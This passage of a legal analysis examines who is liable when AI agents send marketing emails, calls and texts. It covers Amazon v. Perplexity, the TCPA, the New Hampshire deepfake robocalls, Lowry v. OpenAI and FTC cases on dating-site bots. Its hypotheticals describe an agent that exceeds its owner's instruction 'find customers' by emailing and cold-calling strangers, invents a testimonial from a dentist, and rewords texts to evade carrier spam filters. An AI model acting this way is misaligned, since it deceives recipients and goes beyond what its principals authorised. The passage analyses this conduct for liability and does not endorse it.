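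The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took access to mean entering the computer system itself, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). "Whoever" covers people and companies, but the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one that accessed Amazon. The court attributed the access to the user, whose browser had made the contact, rather than to Perplexity, and concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win.

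The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their concern that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

The panel had to deal with *Power Ventures*, in which the same court had held a company liable under the same hacking law for acting through its users' accounts. The panel said the earlier decision had focused on whether Power had authorisation and had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. It drew instead on a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that users' computers had already received, without contacting Meta's servers.

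The ruling is narrow. The panel predicted how one type of claim would fare, based on an early record, and Amazon's lawsuit continues in the district court. The panel stated that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

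Where the software runs could change the answer. At the June hearing, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. The panel did not adopt that view of Comet, but it fits an agent that runs on its provider's servers and logs in with the user's password. Ropes & Gray thinks that agents contacting other companies' servers directly may fare differently, and Wilson Sonsini advises agent operators to avoid such connections. The internet law scholar Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does. He writes that at some point, not yet defined, a provider's involvement will make it the legal actor.

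The court's other conclusion, that the software is not a person, does not depend on where it runs.

### Applying the argument to CAN-SPAM

CAN-SPAM's rules on initiating and procuring email also refer to a "person". The Cyberheat settlement defined a person as a human being or a legal entity, which leaves out software. If courts adopt the Ninth Circuit's view of AI agents, nobody can procure an email from one. The Act would then cover an agent's email only if some human or company originated or transmitted it, or procured another human or company to do so. It seems unlikely, though possible in theory, that a court would find that nobody did, since in *Power Ventures* a single click and a script were enough for three parties to count as initiators.

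The comparison with Amazon's case has limits. More than one person can initiate an email, so a finding that the user did so would not clear the developer or the host. Originating an email can also include writing it and choosing who gets it, and whose computer made the connection matters less for those acts. Lenity would probably matter less too, because an ordinary sales email with no postal address leads to civil penalties, although the Act makes it a crime to knowingly send sexually explicit email without the required labels.

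**A local agent.** Suppose the owner of the Ohio scheduling company had run the agent on an office computer and told it to email dental clinics. The company would be the obvious originator, because its owner gave the order and its own machine sent the mail. If other courts follow the district court's view that relying on someone else's system is no excuse, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that a model wrote the text.

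The developer's position is less certain than Perplexity's was. The developer's servers may have composed every sentence, and writing the text was part of what made Power an originator. But Power was promoting itself and built its script for that one campaign, neither of which is true of the developer of a general-purpose agent. A developer that sells an agent specifically for cold sales email is closer to Power, though it still isn't advertising its own product.

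**A hosted agent.** In the original example, the agent runs on a service's servers and logs in to the scheduling company's email account. The host's own computers contact the email provider, so the host can't rely on the fact that saved Perplexity. Power acted through its users' Facebook accounts in much the same way, and both courts treated Power as an initiator. A court would therefore most likely find that the scheduling company and the host both initiated the emails.

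The host could reply that its customers decide how to use its tools. That is reasonable if the customer wrote the email and supplied the addresses, but the argument is much weaker if the host's software did both.

The owner in the original example typed only "find customers". If the owner had given a human marketer the same two words and offered a commission, the *Impulse Media* test would have protected the company unless the government could prove that the company wanted the marketer to send commercial email. That protection may disappear with an AI agent, because the test comes from the definition of "procure", which does not cover software, and the word "intentionally" does not modify "originate". Read literally, the Act would treat the owner more harshly for using software than for paying a person.

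A court might accept that result, since a marketer who goes too far can be held liable and an AI agent cannot. Or it might decide that nobody originates an email they never meant to send. *Amazon v. Perplexity* does little to settle the matter. Comet's user had asked for help on Amazon, and the court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The scheduling company's agent, by contrast, chose to use email on its own.

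The owner's biggest problem is that someone who gives a sales agent the password to the company's email account will struggle to argue that they never considered it might send sales emails. Adding "don't send spam" to the instructions would help only if the owner meant it. If the owner never checked what the agent was sending, a jury might decide that the owner did not intend to enforce the instruction.

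The owner's legal position also weakens after the first complaint. The Cyberheat court held that the company had to act reasonably to stop its affiliates once it knew what they were doing. An owner who reads a complaint and leaves the agent running could no longer plausibly attribute later emails to the software alone.

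## AI voice calls: the New Hampshire robocalls and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act also makes liability depend on who "initiates" a message, and a federal court has applied that word to calls with an AI-generated voice. The calls imitated President Joe Biden and went to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. They were political rather than commercial, and a human consultant supplied the script, ordered the calls and chose the caller ID. The case involved a chain of people and companies who each knew or could have known what the message was, and it did not address an AI agent that picks the numbers and the words itself.

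### Which calls need consent

Two provisions of the Act restrict calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Without the called person's prior express consent, nobody may "make" such a call to a mobile phone or "initiate" one to a residential landline. If the call advertises something, the consent must be in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Emergency calls need no consent, and neither do most calls to home landlines that advertise nothing. The restrictions cover only outgoing calls, so a company needs no consent to use an AI voice to answer its own phone.

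An ordinary business landline falls outside both provisions. If the Ohio scheduling company's agent had phoned the dental clinics, its calls to reception desks would not have broken the voice rule, but a call to a dentist's mobile would have. An agent that collects numbers from websites would need to check which ones are mobile, because posting a number online is not written consent to an automated sales call. Each unlawful call would carry the usual $500 to $1,500 in damages.

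In February 2024 the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. The ruling drew on a 2020 decision about soundboard calls, in which a human operator listens to the other person and replies by playing recorded clips. The Act still applied to those calls, even though the operator chose the clips, because the voice was a recording. A company whose AI agent talks freely with customers has an even weaker argument that its calls are exempt, since no human operator takes part.

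It could try a different argument on calls to homes. The landline provision applies to a voice used "to deliver a message", words the mobile provision doesn't contain, and a two-way conversation is arguably more than that. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a conversational AI voice agent.

In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, the Ninth Circuit limited the Act's artificial and prerecorded voice restrictions to calls that begin with a prerecorded message, as Backman and Taub (2026) report in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*. The court reasoned that Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of answering the phone to a robot's voice. An AI sales agent that says hello in a synthetic voice would still be covered, but a call that a human opens before handing it to an AI might not be, at least in the western states where the decision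 binds lower courts.

### From the script to the phone line

In November 2023 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked an associate whether he could make an AI recording of Biden's voice. The associate was a New Orleans magician, according to the National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025). On January 19, 2024, four days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Kramer gave the magician a script that urged Democrats to "save" their vote for the general election in November.

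According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting, which runs calling campaigns, to play the recording to about 25,000 phone numbers. He told the company to display the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party, who had not agreed to this. Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a line about how to opt out, and the line gave Sullivan's personal number.

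Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of its affiliate, Life Corporation, which routed calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo put them on the public phone network and vouched for the caller ID at the highest level of the industry's authentication system, although it had not verified any link between the caller and the number. The FCC counted 9,581 calls sent by 7:12 p.m. on January 21.

| Party | Part in the calls | Outcome |
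|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Supplied the script, ordered the calls, chose the false caller ID | $6 million FCC penalty; $22,500 in damages to three voters; acquitted of state crimes |
| Kramer's associate | Made the recording | Not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |
| Maker of the voice-cloning tool | Supplied the software | Not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Ran the campaign and supplied the equipment | Settled with the voters for a compliance plan and no payment |
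| Lingo Telecom | Put calls on the public network | $1 million settlement with the FCC, which had proposed $2 million; dismissed from the voters' lawsuit by agreement |

The FCC penalized Kramer for displaying false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, which violates the Truth in Caller ID Act, and Lingo for failing to authenticate the calls properly. Neither penalty was for using an AI voice. Only the private lawsuit enforced the voice rule. Three voters and two branches of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, brought it in March 2024.

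Kramer never responded to the lawsuit. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, with $1,500 for the TCPA violation and $6,000 under New Hampshire's election laws. The TCPA amount was the basic $500 tripled because Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly. The Center Square reported that District Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation and entered a default judgment against Kramer. If all 9,581 calls had led to successful TCPA claims, the damages would have been between $4.8 million and $14.4 million.

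Kramer said he would not pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He pointed to his acquittal that June on charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge. The Congressional Research Service found that illegal robocallers rarely pay their FCC fines, partly because the FCC cannot sue to collect them. The FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two.

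The *Consent Judgment* (2025) restricts how Voice Broadcasting and Life do business more than it penalizes them financially. An employee must listen to every recorded message and approve the campaign before any calls go out. Clients must sign a statement for each caller ID they use, and the companies must drop any client whose campaign is found to use spoofed numbers or to threaten or coerce people. Advance approval works for recorded messages, but a conversational agent composes its sentences during the call. A reviewer could check the agent's instructions and some test calls, but could not approve in advance what it will say.

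### Who initiates a call

Before settling, Voice Broadcasting and Life had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not "initiated" any calls. The TCPA does not define the word, so in *League of Women Voters v. Kramer*, decided on March 26, 2025, Judge McAuliffe relied on two FCC rulings.

Under the FCC's 2015 ruling, a court asks who took the steps necessary to physically place the call and whether anyone else was "so involved" that the law should treat them as having initiated it too. The court considers all the circumstances, including whether a calling platform willfully helped clients fake their caller ID or knowingly let them use its service for unlawful purposes. In the same ruling, the FCC applied the test to two apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts. It treated Glide as responsible for the messages because the app sent them largely on its own, but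 not TextMe, because its users chose whom to invite and pressed send.

Judge McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that neither Voice Broadcasting nor Life had initiated the calls. Both could still be liable, depending on what they knew and how involved they were. The opt-out sentence was important evidence, because a company that suggests adding a sentence to a message presumably knows what the rest says. McAuliffe also rejected the companies' argument that political calls to landlines are exempt. Even if the calls needed no consent, they had to include a working way to opt out, and giving a stranger's private phone number did not meet that requirement.

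The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire drew on earlier cases about companies that stand between the caller and the recipient. In *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), a federal court in Wisconsin wrote that a provider of automatic dialling cannot "blithely sit back and blame his customers". In 2023, a federal court in Florida let claims against Smartbiz, a carrier, proceed partly because the company had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls and kept connecting such calls. Neither decision held a company liable merely because its equipment carried an unlawful call.

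The settlement came two months after McAuliffe's order, so no court decided whether Voice Broadcasting or Life had initiated the calls or was liable in some other way.

In 2013 the FCC ruled, in a matter involving the satellite television company DISH Network, that a seller does not necessarily initiate a call that an outside telemarketer places for it, but can be vicariously liable for the call under ordinary agency law. The seller can be liable if the telemarketer acts under its authority and control, if it has led others to believe that the telemarketer is authorised, or if it ratifies the calls afterwards, for instance by knowingly keeping the customers they brought in.

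Kramer had dialled no numbers himself, but the magistrate judge treated Voice Broadcasting and Life as his agents and applied vicarious liability. Kramer had defaulted, so nobody argued his side. When a defendant does contest a claim, it can fail early. Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) describes *Ortega v. Powur*, in which a man received several calls marketing solar products. The court dismissed his case in March 2026 because he had not plausibly alleged that the unidentified callers were Powur's agents.

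### How much the FCC's view counts

In *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that district courts in civil enforcement cases are not bound by the FCC's reading of the Act. They must interpret it themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. McAuliffe had issued his order three months earlier. The magistrate judge's October 2025 analysis of TCPA liability relied on that order and did not discuss *McKesson*.

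Some courts have already used this freedom. In February 2026, a federal court in Georgia joined a growing number that refuse to treat a text message as a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *District Courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not Call claims*.

The FCC's ruling on AI voices should hold up fairly well, because "artificial" naturally describes a synthesised voice even without the FCC's interpretation. The "so involved" test is more vulnerable, because a court could decide that a company that did not place a call did not initiate it, however much it helped. Claimants would then have to prove vicarious liability. The DISH Network ruling depends less on deference to the FCC, since it mostly applies general agency law that courts would use anyway.

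The FCC has also proposed rules for AI calls. Its August 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, would require callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of each call and to mention AI-generated calls when asking for consent. The proposed definition of an AI-generated call includes voices and text produced by large language models, so it would cover a conversational sales agent. But the duties would fall on "callers", which leaves open whether that means the business, the host of the agent or both.

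As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Its most recent changes to the TCPA rules, which took effect on November 25, mainly concern opt-outs from informational calls. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that opting out in response to a marketing call still revokes consent to all future marketing calls from that caller. A business with several sales agents would therefore have to make sure an opt-out given to one of them reaches the rest. H.R. 1027, a bill pending in Congress, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human.

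Another request, from the conservative group Club for Growth, would let political callers phone mobiles with AI-generated voices without consent. The FCC invited comments on it in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group told the Associated Press that political speech should be treated at least as well as delivery updates. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have ruled on the request. The waiver would cover only noncommercial calls, so it would not apply to an AI agent making sales calls.

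### When the agent picks the number and the words

Suppose the owner of the scheduling company types "find customers" and connects the agent to a voice service. The agent decides to call dentists' mobile phones, writes its own pitch and delivers it in a synthetic voice. Without the dentists' consent, the calls are unlawful even if nobody intended them. Liability is harder to assign here than in Kramer's case, because he chose the message and ordered a particular set of calls, and no person did either here.

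**The business.** The simplest argument against the scheduling company is that it placed the calls itself, using software as its dialler, since it chose the goal and connected the phone service. The company could respond that the FCC referred to involvement in "a specific telephone call", and that the owner knew of none. This defence has some force against a claim that the owner was "so involved". It is weaker against a claim that the company physically placed the calls, because a person can normally start an automatic dialler without knowing each number it will call.

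Vicarious liability is a poor alternative if the AI agent is the only "telemarketer." Agency law assumes the agent is a person, and the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool. The company that hosts the agent is a legal person, so the scheduling company could in principle be liable for calls the host places on its behalf. But a small business that subscribes to a standard service and accepts its terms has little control over how the host works, so a claimant might have trouble showing that the host was the business's agent.

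An agent's host could be more exposed to liability than Voice Broadcasting. Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting a finished recording and a caller ID, whereas the host's software chooses the recipients, writes the pitch and places the call. The host looks more like Glide than TextMe, because the customer never selects a recipient or presses send. If the host physically places the calls, a claimant may not need to prove that the host knew they were unlawful.

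The host's best argument is that it only carries out its customer's instructions, as an ordinary dialling service does. This argument would be stronger if the customer had uploaded a contact list and approved a script. If the host doesn't count as having placed the calls, its knowledge becomes important, and there it is in a better position than Voice Broadcasting, which appears to have known the content of the message. Possibly no employee of the host has heard the agent's pitch. Complaints from recipients would make it harder for the host to claim it didn't know, especially if it keeps transcripts and could easily check them.

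A carrier that only connects the calls has the least to do with the agent's choices. Its risk comes mainly from ignoring warnings, as Smartbiz allegedly did, or from vouching for numbers it has not verified, as Lingo did. In 2026, FCC chair Brendan Carr proposed stricter duties for carriers to know which companies they accept traffic from, according to an FCC announcement. These duties would apply whether a human or an AI agent started the call.

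The developer of the voice-cloning tool was not a defendant in the New Hampshire case, so the case did not settle whether it was liable. A developer that only supplies a model, while another company connects it to the phone network, does not physically place the call. Under the "so involved" test, a claimant would need to show more than that, such as that the developer built the product for cold calling or knew what a particular customer was doing. *Lowry v. OpenAI* raises a similar question about marketing texts.

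Damages would also depend on whose knowledge the court considers. The court tripled Kramer's damages because he had deliberately misled voters. An owner who did not know the agent was making calls could argue for the basic $500 per call, at least for calls made before the first complaint arrived.

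## A suit against a model developer over marketing texts: Lowry v. OpenAI

In December 2025 William Lowry, a Virginia consumer, sued OpenAI under the TCPA over marketing texts from another company's campaign. TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls/Texts*, a post on a law firm's blog, describes the complaint. The texts came through Fresh Start Group, using phone numbers from Twilio, a service that lets software send texts and place calls. Lowry blames Twilio as well as OpenAI.

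Lowry wants to represent everyone in the United States who was on the national do-not-call list and received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if OpenAI did not have their consent. The blogger sees "massive hurdles", but thinks the suit might have merit if Lowry can show that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that customers were constantly using its products to break the law. The texts are described as "user initiated" in the post's headline, so the case may be about a business that used a model to write its messages rather than an AI agent that decided to send them.

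The status of the case is unclear. As of early December 2026, neither news coverage nor free court databases appear to identify the court or show any ruling, settlement or dismissal.

### Which rule an AI-written text can break

The TCPA's restrictions on artificial voices are of little use against texts, because texts make no sound. In *Risher v. Adecco*, a man who had received texts about job openings from a chatbot argued that it had a metaphorical "voice" because its messages were meant to feel like a conversation. A federal court in California did not think the argument frivolous but dismissed the case, according to Fuller and Flynn, two lawyers who defend against such claims. Even a text that includes a recorded voice may not be covered. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, which concerned a text with a video attached, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the text was a "call" but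 not that it was an artificial-voice call, Mondaq reports.

The Act also restricts automatic diallers, but the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that a dialler counts only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Anthony Trupia sued a car business over texts about vehicle servicing from an AI assistant named "Amber". According to Midpage's summary, *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises LLC* (2025), the federal court in Oklahoma held that calling the texts automated and AI-written did not show that the business had used such a dialler, and that a text is not a voice. The court dismissed the federal claims and sent the state-law claims back to state court.

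An AI agent that researches each recipient is even less like a random dialler than Amber was, so this claim gets weaker the more carefully an agent picks people and tailors its pitch. TCPAWorld's *Implausible ATDS Claims Against Debt Collector Tossed* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that directly targeting specific individuals weighs against finding that a dialler is the kind the Act covers.

That leaves the do-not-call rule, which applies whatever technology the sender uses. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained in 2021 that nobody may "initiate" a telephone solicitation to a residential subscriber who has put their number on the national registry. A person who receives more than one such call within 12 months "by or on behalf of the same entity" can sue. Lowry's proposed class consists of people on the registry, so his case seems to rest on this rule.

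Courts disagree about whether a text is a "telephone call" under the provision that allows these suits. Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented texts to DNC numbers* (2026) counted at least 10 district court decisions in the year to July 2026 holding that a text is not a call, and at least twice as many holding that it is. On July 14 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, became the first federal appeals court to rule that the provision does not cover texts.

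That case, *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, concerned marketing texts from a company that provides home sleep tests. The judges noted that Congress had updated other parts of the Act to cover texts, but not this one. According to Nixon Peabody's *Seventh Circuit holds TCPA Do Not Call rules don't cover texts* (2026), they added that unwanted calls can tie up a line someone needs in an emergency, whereas a recipient can ignore a text. They also declined to defer to a 2024 FCC order that extended do-not-call protection to texts.

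The Ninth Circuit reads the Act more broadly. In April 2026 a federal court in Arizona followed its precedent and let a man pursue TCPA claims against a convenience store chain and a mobile marketing company. Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) reports that he alleged receiving 350 unwanted texts, 146 of them before 8 a.m. More appeals are likely. A California judge has allowed Hugo Boss to seek an early appeal in a similar case, and Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)* (2026) notes that a Georgia ruling against text recipients is already before the Eleventh Circuit.

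If Lowry sued at home in Virginia, neither the Seventh nor the Ninth Circuit's view binds the judge. Whether the do-not-call rules protect mobile phones at all may also matter there. *Are Cell Phones “Residential Telephones” Under the TCPA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a recent Virginia case over that question.

Recipients who cannot sue under the do-not-call rule may still have a claim under state telemarketing law. The FCC can also still enforce the rule itself, as Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA* points out.

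### The sender, Twilio and OpenAI

Even if the rule covers the texts, Lowry has to show who placed them, or who was "so involved" in placing them as to count as an initiator under the FCC's test.

If Fresh Start chose the numbers and started the campaign, it initiated the texts, even though a model wrote them. If Fresh Start was working for another business, that business could be vicariously liable, but Lowry would need to show more than that the texts advertised its products. In *Matthews v. Senior Life*, a federal court in Virginia dismissed a complaint that did not plausibly link an insurer to making the calls, even though nobody disputed that the calls concerned its products. Faegre Drinker's *Court Dismisses TCPA Case Due to Failure to Plausibly Allege* (2025) presents the decision as a reminder to other claimants. The decision would also help a business if an outside promoter's AI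 agent had advertised its products without its involvement.

Supplying phone numbers is probably not enough to make Twilio liable. In 2019, the National Law Review described the majority rule as the one in *Franklin*, where a court treated a platform as a "mere conduit" for its customers' messages. But in *Hurley v. Messer* (2018), a federal court in West Virginia held that a platform might be directly liable if it had the right to control its client's illegal calls and knew about them. Lowry would therefore want evidence that Twilio had received complaints about Fresh Start or had helped run the campaign.

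The case against OpenAI is even weaker if Fresh Start only used a model to write the text and then sent it through Twilio. OpenAI's software would have written the advertisement, but the test is about placing the message, and OpenAI might never have seen a phone number. "Should have known" is also a looser standard than the FCC's, which is whether a platform "knowingly allowed" unlawful use. OpenAI surely knows that some customers write marketing texts with its models, but that doesn't mean it knew Fresh Start was texting people on the registry.

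The phrase "by or on behalf of the same entity" is another obstacle to the claim against OpenAI. Fresh Start's texts promoted its own business or a client's, not OpenAI's, so it is hard to see how they were sent by or for OpenAI unless OpenAI itself counts as an initiator. After *McKesson*, a court might also reject the "so involved" test.

### What kept two platforms in court

Two rulings against sending platforms give a better idea of what Lowry would have to prove. Both came before trial, when the judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so neither found the platform liable.

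In the first, a Las Vegas theatre business had used Twilio to send hundreds of thousands of advertising texts. Twilio argued that it only transmitted them. In *Bauman v. Saxe Management LLC et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada refused to dismiss the TCPA claim because the plaintiffs alleged that Twilio had supplied tailored code, controlled when each text went out and assigned the business a marketing specialist to help the campaign succeed. The judge also stressed the allegation that Twilio had helped the texts get past carriers' spam filters. The ruling relied on deference to the FCC, so it carries less weight since *McKesson*.

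The second ruling, *Connor v. ServiceQuik*, came from a federal court in Colorado in October 2025. Jay Connor received two texts sent through the Woosender platform. He alleged that Woosender sent them itself and did more than provide software, "actually setting up" customers' campaigns and giving them "intimate support". TCPAWorld's *Platform Liabile for Illegal Calls* quotes the judge's conclusion that this was enough to allege a "direct connection" between Woosender and the texts. It also warns that even a platform's training or sales staff could now create liability by helping customers too much.

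An AI model that acts as an agent could do most of what the plaintiffs accused the two platforms of doing:

| Activity | Allegation against Twilio | Allegation against Woosender | AI model acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the messages | Helped to create and sort them | Set up customers' campaigns | Writes each text |
| Choosing recipients | None; the theatre business obtained the numbers | None in the passage the blog quotes | Yes, if told only to find customers |
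| Sending | Controlled timing and delivery | Sent the texts | Yes, if connected to a messaging account |
| Avoiding spam filters | Gave advice and helped to obtain a special sending number | None in the passage the blog quotes | Possibly, if it rewords texts that carriers block |
| Allowing known misuse | Knowingly allowed automated texts | None in the passage the blog quotes | Depends on what the developer's staff know |

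The most important difference may be that an agent can choose the recipients, which Twilio's customer did for itself. Under the FCC's reasoning about the invitation app Glide, a developer should not escape liability just because its software gives the campaign help that Woosender's staff allegedly gave in person.

But the developer may not be running the agent. If Fresh Start's own software used an OpenAI model to choose recipients and write the messages, then passed the output to Twilio, Fresh Start physically placed the texts. If the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent instructions directly to Twilio, OpenAI would be the host as well as the developer, and its position would be much closer to Woosender's. TCPAWorld's account does not specify which product Fresh Start used or how it was connected.

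Knowledge is harder to prove against OpenAI than against a campaign specialist. A specialist who helps a customer avoid spam filters knows what the customer is doing, whereas OpenAI's staff may never read a text that a model writes. A complaint that identified the customer and the campaign would make knowledge easier to prove, particularly if OpenAI then left the account open. Other developers also have reason to worry. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned in a securities filing that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

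### From 10,000 texts to a nationwide class

The do-not-call provision allows damages of up to $500 per text, or more if the recipient proves a larger loss. If an agent sent 10,000 unlawful marketing texts to people on the registry, damages at $500 each would come to $5 million, or up to $15 million if the court found the violations willful or knowing.

Exposure also depends on how the agent distributes its texts, because the Act allows a do-not-call claim only for someone who receives more than one within 12 months. If the agent sends two texts to each of 5,000 people, damages could reach $5 million, but if it sends one to each of 10,000 people, nobody has a do-not-call claim. An agent that sends reminders would therefore create far more exposure than one that contacts each prospect once.

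A text of more than 160 characters may count as two messages. The court in the Woosender case also considered this question, and TCPAWorld's *One Message or Two* (2025) calls the answer bad news for defendants. If each of the 10,000 texts counted as two, the basic maximum would rise to $10 million, and a recipient might be able to sue over a single long text.

Actual awards can be much lower. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Texas agreed that texts are calls and recommended a default judgment against a car dealer that never appeared in court. National Law Review's *Texts Are Calls* (2026) reports that the plaintiff would still receive only a fraction of what he asked for.

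TCPAWorld puts OpenAI's theoretical exposure at more than $1 trillion. The blogger's impression, offered without data, is that customers use OpenAI's products for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day. If the figure were 200 million and 1% were unlawful, there would be 2 million violations and $1 billion in damages a day, or about $1.46 trillion over the four years a claim can cover. The total is right only if OpenAI is liable for all of its customers' unlawful calls and texts.

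It also assumes that a court would certify the class, letting Lowry sue for everyone in his definition. The blogger, who otherwise takes the suit seriously, says such a broad class would never succeed. Its members would have received texts from thousands of unrelated businesses, each with its own records of who had agreed to receive them. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025) describes a California case in which a much smaller class failed because the court found that one man's evidence about lack of consent was not typical of the group he wanted to represent.

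Identifying the class members would also be a problem, since an ordinary text does not show which company's model wrote it. OpenAI might have a record of the wording but not the phone number, while Twilio might have the number but not know who wrote the text. A federal court in Pennsylvania recently refused to certify a TCPA class because its members were not ascertainable, according to *TCPA Tracker* (2026).

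Without a class action, someone who received two texts could usually recover no more than $1,000, or $3,000 if a court tripled the damages. That would not cover the cost of a contested case against OpenAI.

A class limited to people who received Fresh Start's texts would have a better chance of being certified. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada certified a class in part in the Twilio case, where all the texts came from one theatre business's campaign. But Lowry would have to prove what OpenAI did or knew about Fresh Start's campaign, and could not rely on how OpenAI's customers use its models in general.

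## Businesses held to what their own bots said: dating sites, Air Canada and the British guidance

Lowry blames the company whose model wrote the messages. In earlier disputes over false automated messages, regulators and customers pursued the business that used the bot. The FTC reached settlements with two operators of dating sites whose bots posed as interested members, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice. These bots were much simpler than an AI agent, but the businesses using them also hadn't written each false message individually.

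### The test for deception

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) drew three requirements from decided cases. The seller must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer in the same situation. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product.

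Intent is not required. It matters only as evidence that a claim was material, which the FTC infers if it can show that the seller meant to imply the claim. A seller cannot defend itself by showing that it meant no harm.

In the running example, the agent claims in an email to 1,000 clinics that a Denver dentist cut missed appointments by 40%. A reasonable reader would conclude that the dentist exists, uses the software and got that result. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, and it expects more of a doctor reading a drug advertisement than of the general public. But dental training would not help a reader recognize that the Denver dentist was invented. The FTC also treats small businesses as consumers under Section 5, so the clinics are protected too.

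Materiality is easy to show, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A vaguer boast, such as "the scheduling tool dentists love", might pass as puffery (exaggeration that ordinary readers don't take seriously), but a claim that names a city and a percentage would not.

The FTC does not have to find a clinic that believed the email, because the test is whether a message is likely to mislead. A correction the next morning would not undo the violation, since under the policy statement a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A correction would still limit the harm and might make the FTC less interested in the case.

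The 1983 statement has little to offer on whose representation an automated message is.

### Fake members at JDI Dating and Ashley Madison

JDI Dating, based in England, ran 18 dating websites with free and paid memberships. Soon after joining, people received email notifications that another user had sent them a "wink", according to the FTC. Other messages expressed romantic interest or a desire to meet. Free members had to buy a subscription, at $10 to $30 a month, to reply.

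The messages almost always came from "Virtual Cupids", computer-generated profiles that JDI designed to look like real people nearby. The only clue was a small icon on the profile page, a "v" inside a "C", which the FTC thought users were unlikely to notice or understand. The FTC charged JDI and William Mark Thomas, who ran the service with JDI, with misrepresenting where the messages came from and with renewing subscriptions without proper disclosure or consent. In October 2014 they agreed to pay $616,165, which covered both charges.

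The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2014) required JDI to tell people clearly, before they enrolled, that some messages would come from computer-generated profiles, but it did not ban the bots.

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used a similar method on a larger scale. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) counted 28,417 "engager profiles" on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. Staff of the site's owner, Ruby Corp., had built them from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members without credits, who had to pay before they could write back.

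Real women were scarce on Ashley Madison, where men had created about 15.8 million of the 19 million US profiles. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) reports that a journalist had uncovered internal documents linking 80% of first purchases to men trying to communicate with a bot.

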